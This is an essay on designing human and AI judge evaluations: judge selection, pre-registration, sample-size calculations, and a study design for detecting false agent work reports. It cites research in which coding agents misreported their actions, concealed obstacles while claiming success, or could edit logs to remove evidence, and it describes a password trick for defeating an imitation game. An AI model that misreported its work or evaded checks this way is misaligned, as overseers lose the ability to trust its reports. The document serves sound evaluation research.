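Style matching tries to remove differences in wording before judges see the answers, for example by having software rewrite both in a common format. Style control on the Arena site adjusts for these differences afterwards. Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers, which supports style matching, but no experiment has shown that rewriting makes safety ratings more accurate. Rewriting can also change what an answer claims. If an assistant wrote "I think the tests passed" and the software shortens this to "The tests passed", it has turned an honest report into a false one, so somebody has to check that the claims are the same before and after.

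*Frontier models need only one text* found that having an AI rewrite a person's text only partly prevents language models from identifying the author. Mitropolsky and colleagues tried a simpler method, telling their AI judges to ignore style and identity. Most of the results they checked stayed much the same, but some changed, especially when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge.

### Preparing the judges

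The case for selecting judges by skill is strongest for articles, where the majority vote of five experienced editors of AI text was wrong on only one of 300. Russell and colleagues paid each expert about $865 for verdicts and explanations on all 300, or just under $3 an article.

Selecting judges by their scores can let in people who were only lucky. If 100 people guess on 20 texts each, about two of them will get 15 or more right. The evaluator should therefore test the best scorers again on new texts. The evaluator should also repeat the test when a new model comes out, since one of the five editors missed most of the articles by o1-pro.

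Feedback has the best evidence, because Milička and colleagues assigned it at random and found that it improved accuracy. It requires cases with known answers, and judges may learn the habits of one system instead of a general skill. Feedback should be given only in training, before scoring starts, or later verdicts will reflect a different level of skill from earlier ones. The Czech study also shows why attention checks are worth including, because 33 of its 291 participants failed simple questions about what they had just read and were excluded.

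Having judges read a transcript twice requires little more than their time. Repeated viewing exposes many magic tricks that rely on misdirecting attention, but nobody seems to have tested whether judges catch more when they reread a transcript. Rereading probably won't help judges who noticed the right thing but misunderstood it. Giving judges a specific task for the second reading, such as finding the evidence for each claim, might work better than asking them to read more carefully.

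### Fixing the rules in advance

Registering the pass criteria before the test stops an evaluator from choosing whichever rule gives the preferred answer. This takes almost no effort, but the registered rule may still be bad. In the Finnish game, the researchers registered a rule that a machine could pass because there were too few games to detect a difference. The registration should therefore state the number of judgments, the exact version of the system, the reasons for excluding a judge and the acceptable size of error.

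In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which are some of the strictest anyone has written for an imitation game. Each side names one member of a three-person committee, and those two choose a third with a middle position. The committee runs the test and appoints three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know personally or by reputation.

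Each judge interviews the computer and all three humans by text for two hours each, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The witnesses may invent their life histories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank for humanness is at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the three humans.

The ranking protects against judges who call everyone human. Such judges would let any computer meet the first condition but would still have to rank it above or below real people. Because the committee is balanced, neither side can choose the judges or change the procedure alone. Judges get two hours with each witness, far longer than in any of the contests.

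Three judges are very few, though. Suppose that a computer has a 30% chance of fooling each judge independently. It will fool at least two of them with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

or about 22% of the time. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't say how many the computer has to pass. If one were enough, a computer this weak would meet the first condition in about 52% of sessions, although the ranking would stop some of these passes. The rules also allow earlier sessions before the final one in 2029. And they include no known bad system, so a pass could reflect judges who had stopped trying by the eighth hour.

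### How people catch false reports now

Safety evaluators increasingly need to know whether an agent has described its work truthfully. People have mostly discovered false reports by accident. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of what went wrong when they delegated work to agents. In 679 of these accounts, about 10%, the agent had misreported its own actions. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user later found that it had left one unchanged.

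Such complaints can't show how often agents misreport, because they leave out every false report that the user believed. Larger counts have the same problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Tang and colleagues found reporting errors by looking for developers' objections.

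Even an attentive reader can learn little about what an agent did from its report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 actions. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone reading only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. These figures were no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a sparse report is not a warning sign. Reports did not generally resemble the agent's original plan more than its actual work, but they leaned further toward the plan when the agent had departed further from it, which is when a user most needs an accurate account.

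Checking the result of the task isn't always enough either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* points out that an agent can succeed at a task and still misdescribe what it observed or what its files contain. Judges therefore have to check the agent's report against the log. That can be a lot to read, as the sessions studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich averaged about 61 actions each. The log may also record that a command ran but not whether it worked, and an agent that can edit the log could remove the evidence.

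People in these studies seldom judge honesty themselves. They complain about agents or check the software that does the judging. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand two measurements that relied on a language model, and they drew no conclusions from the one that failed.

Jones and Bergen document their use of human judges much more fully. They let interrogators ask anything, included ELIZA, registered their hypotheses, and knew which witnesses were human. They did not select interrogators by skill or give them feedback, but suggest both as future work.

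### Which assistant told the truth?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether people can tell which of two assistants has truthfully reported its own actions. Both assistants do the same tasks on a computer that records every action in a log they can't edit. Some tasks are impossible because a tool is broken or a file is missing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which agents given such tasks concealed the obstacle and reported success. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to instruct an assistant to lie.

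Before any judge sees the reports, two people compare every claim with the log and mark it as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. A report counts as false if the log contradicts any claim about what the assistant did. Omissions need a separate rule, because honest reports also leave out most actions. The evaluator could list in advance what every report must mention, such as deleted files and failed tests.

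The evaluator then pairs a truthful report with a false one on the same task. Each assistant supplies the false report in half the pairs, so that judges can't score well just by preferring one assistant's manner. This design measures the judges' skill. To estimate how often each assistant lies, the evaluator can check the logs of a random sample of tasks, without using judges.

The evaluator assigns judges at random to three groups. One group reads only the reports, another can also question the assistants, and the third can also read the logs. If only the third group succeeds, the reports and answers probably contained too little evidence, which is an encoding failure. If the third group fails too, its judges had the evidence and didn't use it. Judges who question an assistant must first ask which files it changed, what went wrong and what it did not check, and can then ask whatever they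 like.

Half the pairs keep their original wording, and the rest appear in a common format. A few extra pairs serve as sensitivity checks. In an easy pair, the false report gives the number of updated files as 15 but lists 14. In a hard pair, the assistant left one file unchanged and the evidence is only in the log, so only the third group can fairly be expected to catch it. The deception specialist writes several more false reports. All the judges first practise on other pairs and learn the right answers, but they get no feedback once scoring begins.

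The pass criterion depends on how people will use the verdicts. Judges who are right 60% of the time do better than chance, but they believe the wrong report in four pairs out of ten. An organisation that wants its staff to catch false reports might register a stricter rule, such as requiring the whole 95% interval for the staff's accuracy to lie above 80%.

### How many judgments

Showing that judges do better than chance takes more verdicts than many studies collect. If their true accuracy is 60%, the number of independent judgments needed for an 80% chance of detecting this, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

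n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The judges would have to get about 111 of the 194 right.

Two verdicts from the same judge are usually not independent, because a judge tends to be repeatedly right or repeatedly wrong depending on how good their rule is. If each judge gives m verdicts, and verdicts by the same judge have correlation ρ, the evaluator has to multiply 194 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

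| Verdicts per judge | Correlation (ρ) | Verdicts needed | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not applicable | 194 | 194 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 282 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 369 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 544 | 55 |

Verdicts on the same pair of reports are also related, since some lies are easier to spot than others. Suppose 40 judges each read 8 pairs, and each of 80 pairs gets 4 readers. With a correlation of 0.05 within judges and 0.1 within pairs, the multiplier is

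1 + 7 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.65

The 320 verdicts then give about as much information as 194 independent ones. The evaluator needs 320 verdicts from each group of judges, and has to estimate the correlations among verdicts from a pilot study.

Ignoring the correlation between verdicts from the same judge can make a result look stronger than it is. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) tested whether writers who had seen a warning about AI detection produced text that seemed more human. Judges chose the warned writer's text in 54% of 1,999 comparisons, and an analysis that treated every comparison as independent gave p = 0.0002. If each judge had made 27 comparisons with a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 3.6 times as large, and the result would no longer be statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues avoided correlation within judges by taking a single verdict from each of 3,824 people,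 though several people still judged the same pair.

Small expert panels face a stricter limit: however many verdicts they give, those verdicts can't provide more information than a number of independent verdicts equal to the number of judges divided by ρ. With five experts and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 independent verdicts, so even thousands of verdicts would fall short of 194. The evaluator could still draw conclusions about those five people, but not about experts in general.

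### AI systems as assistants to judges

Software could do some of the judges' work. The Inverse Turing Bench, by Hager and colleagues, tests this on transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. The best AI judges were far more accurate overall than the people who had held the conversations, but the persona prompt fooled them too.

| Judge | Correct when the AI had no persona | Correct when it had one |
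|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

An assistant that makes the same mistakes as the judges may only make the judges more confident. GPTZero would be a better partner, since personas hardly affected it and it struggled mainly with ELIZA, which both language models always identified as a machine. Hager and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but have not tested this. GPTZero was also right more often when it compared two conversations (89%) than when it classified one at a time (77%), which supports showing judges conversations in pairs.

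Mitropolsky and colleagues tested AI judges in live conversations in May 2026. In their game, model A passes against model B if B can't reliably tell A's imitation from another copy of B:

P(B judges correctly) ≤ ½ + ε

Here ε is a small margin that the experimenter chooses. Nine models played 2,160 of these games. Their combined scores for judging and imitating ranked them in roughly the same order as standard benchmarks, but models that were good at one skill were not always good at the other. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator and fooled other models 91% of the time, yet as a judge it was right only 55% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, at 81%. An evaluator should therefore choose an AI judge by testing how well it judges, not by its general ability.

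The same paper describes a simple way to defeat the game, in which all copies of B know a secret password and B recognises them at once by asking for it. A safety evaluator should worry that a judge from the same developer as the tested system might recognise it and treat it differently. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk.

Newer models are much better at recognising AI text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, which performed similarly, cost $27 per thousand documents, about a hundredth of what Russell and colleagues paid their experts.

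But a detector can fail on a new model or an unusual kind of text. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical writing just after GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 came out. One of its own detectors caught only 27% of GPT-6's proofs. After retraining with 1,150 passages from the two new models, about 1.5% of its training data, it caught 65%. The evaluator has to retest a detector after every major model release, just as they would have to retest a human expert.

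### Why a good AI judge may explain itself badly

An AI judge's reasons can be unreliable even when its verdicts are accurate. GPT-5 correctly named many of the features that predicted its choices, but misreported the direction in which some of them had influenced those choices. Zhao and colleagues asked for the explanation only after GPT-5 had given its verdict. The score depended only on whether the verdict was right, so an inaccurate explanation did not affect the score.

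The November 2026 study of authorship contains a similar case. About 10% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than language models. These verdicts probably rested on something else, though a reader would naturally conclude that the date had decided them. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four verdicts changed on either question they asked, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

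Asking for explanations can still be worthwhile. It raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by more than 10 points on one kind of document. However, an evaluator should not treat a plausible explanation as additional evidence for the verdict.

In the design with two assistants, the AI could instead point to the line in the log that contradicts a claim. A judge can check that line without needing to know how the AI found it. The AI may still miss a contradiction, and judges may stop searching if it finds none. To measure this, the evaluator could record each judge's verdict before and after showing the AI's findings, and include some cases where the AI is wrong.

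### Experts and ordinary users

Once the evaluator has selected judges, trained them and given them software, they no longer resemble the people who will use the system. This is a serious objection to these safeguards if the verdict is meant to predict what the public will believe.

Safety evaluations should use two panels, one of experts and one of untrained users, and report their results separately. Averaging the results would hide the difference between the groups, which is the most useful information. If experts are right 80% of the time and users 52%, the average of 66% describes neither group. Llama's overall win rate in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games similarly hid a large difference between Prolific workers and undergraduates.

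If the expert panel can identify the false reports and the user panel can't, the reports contain usable evidence, but the organisation shouldn't rely on ordinary users to notice it. If neither panel can, training users is unlikely to help unless they also get the logs. If the users do better than the experts, the evaluator should suspect that the experts are using an outdated rule, or that the users have found an accidental clue such as the length of the reports.

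A second panel roughly doubles the cost of the judges, and comparing the two panels takes more verdicts than comparing either with chance. Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy requires about 356 independent verdicts from each panel. An evaluator who can't afford that should recruit users if the decision depends on whom the system would mislead, or experts if it depends on whether anyone could catch it.
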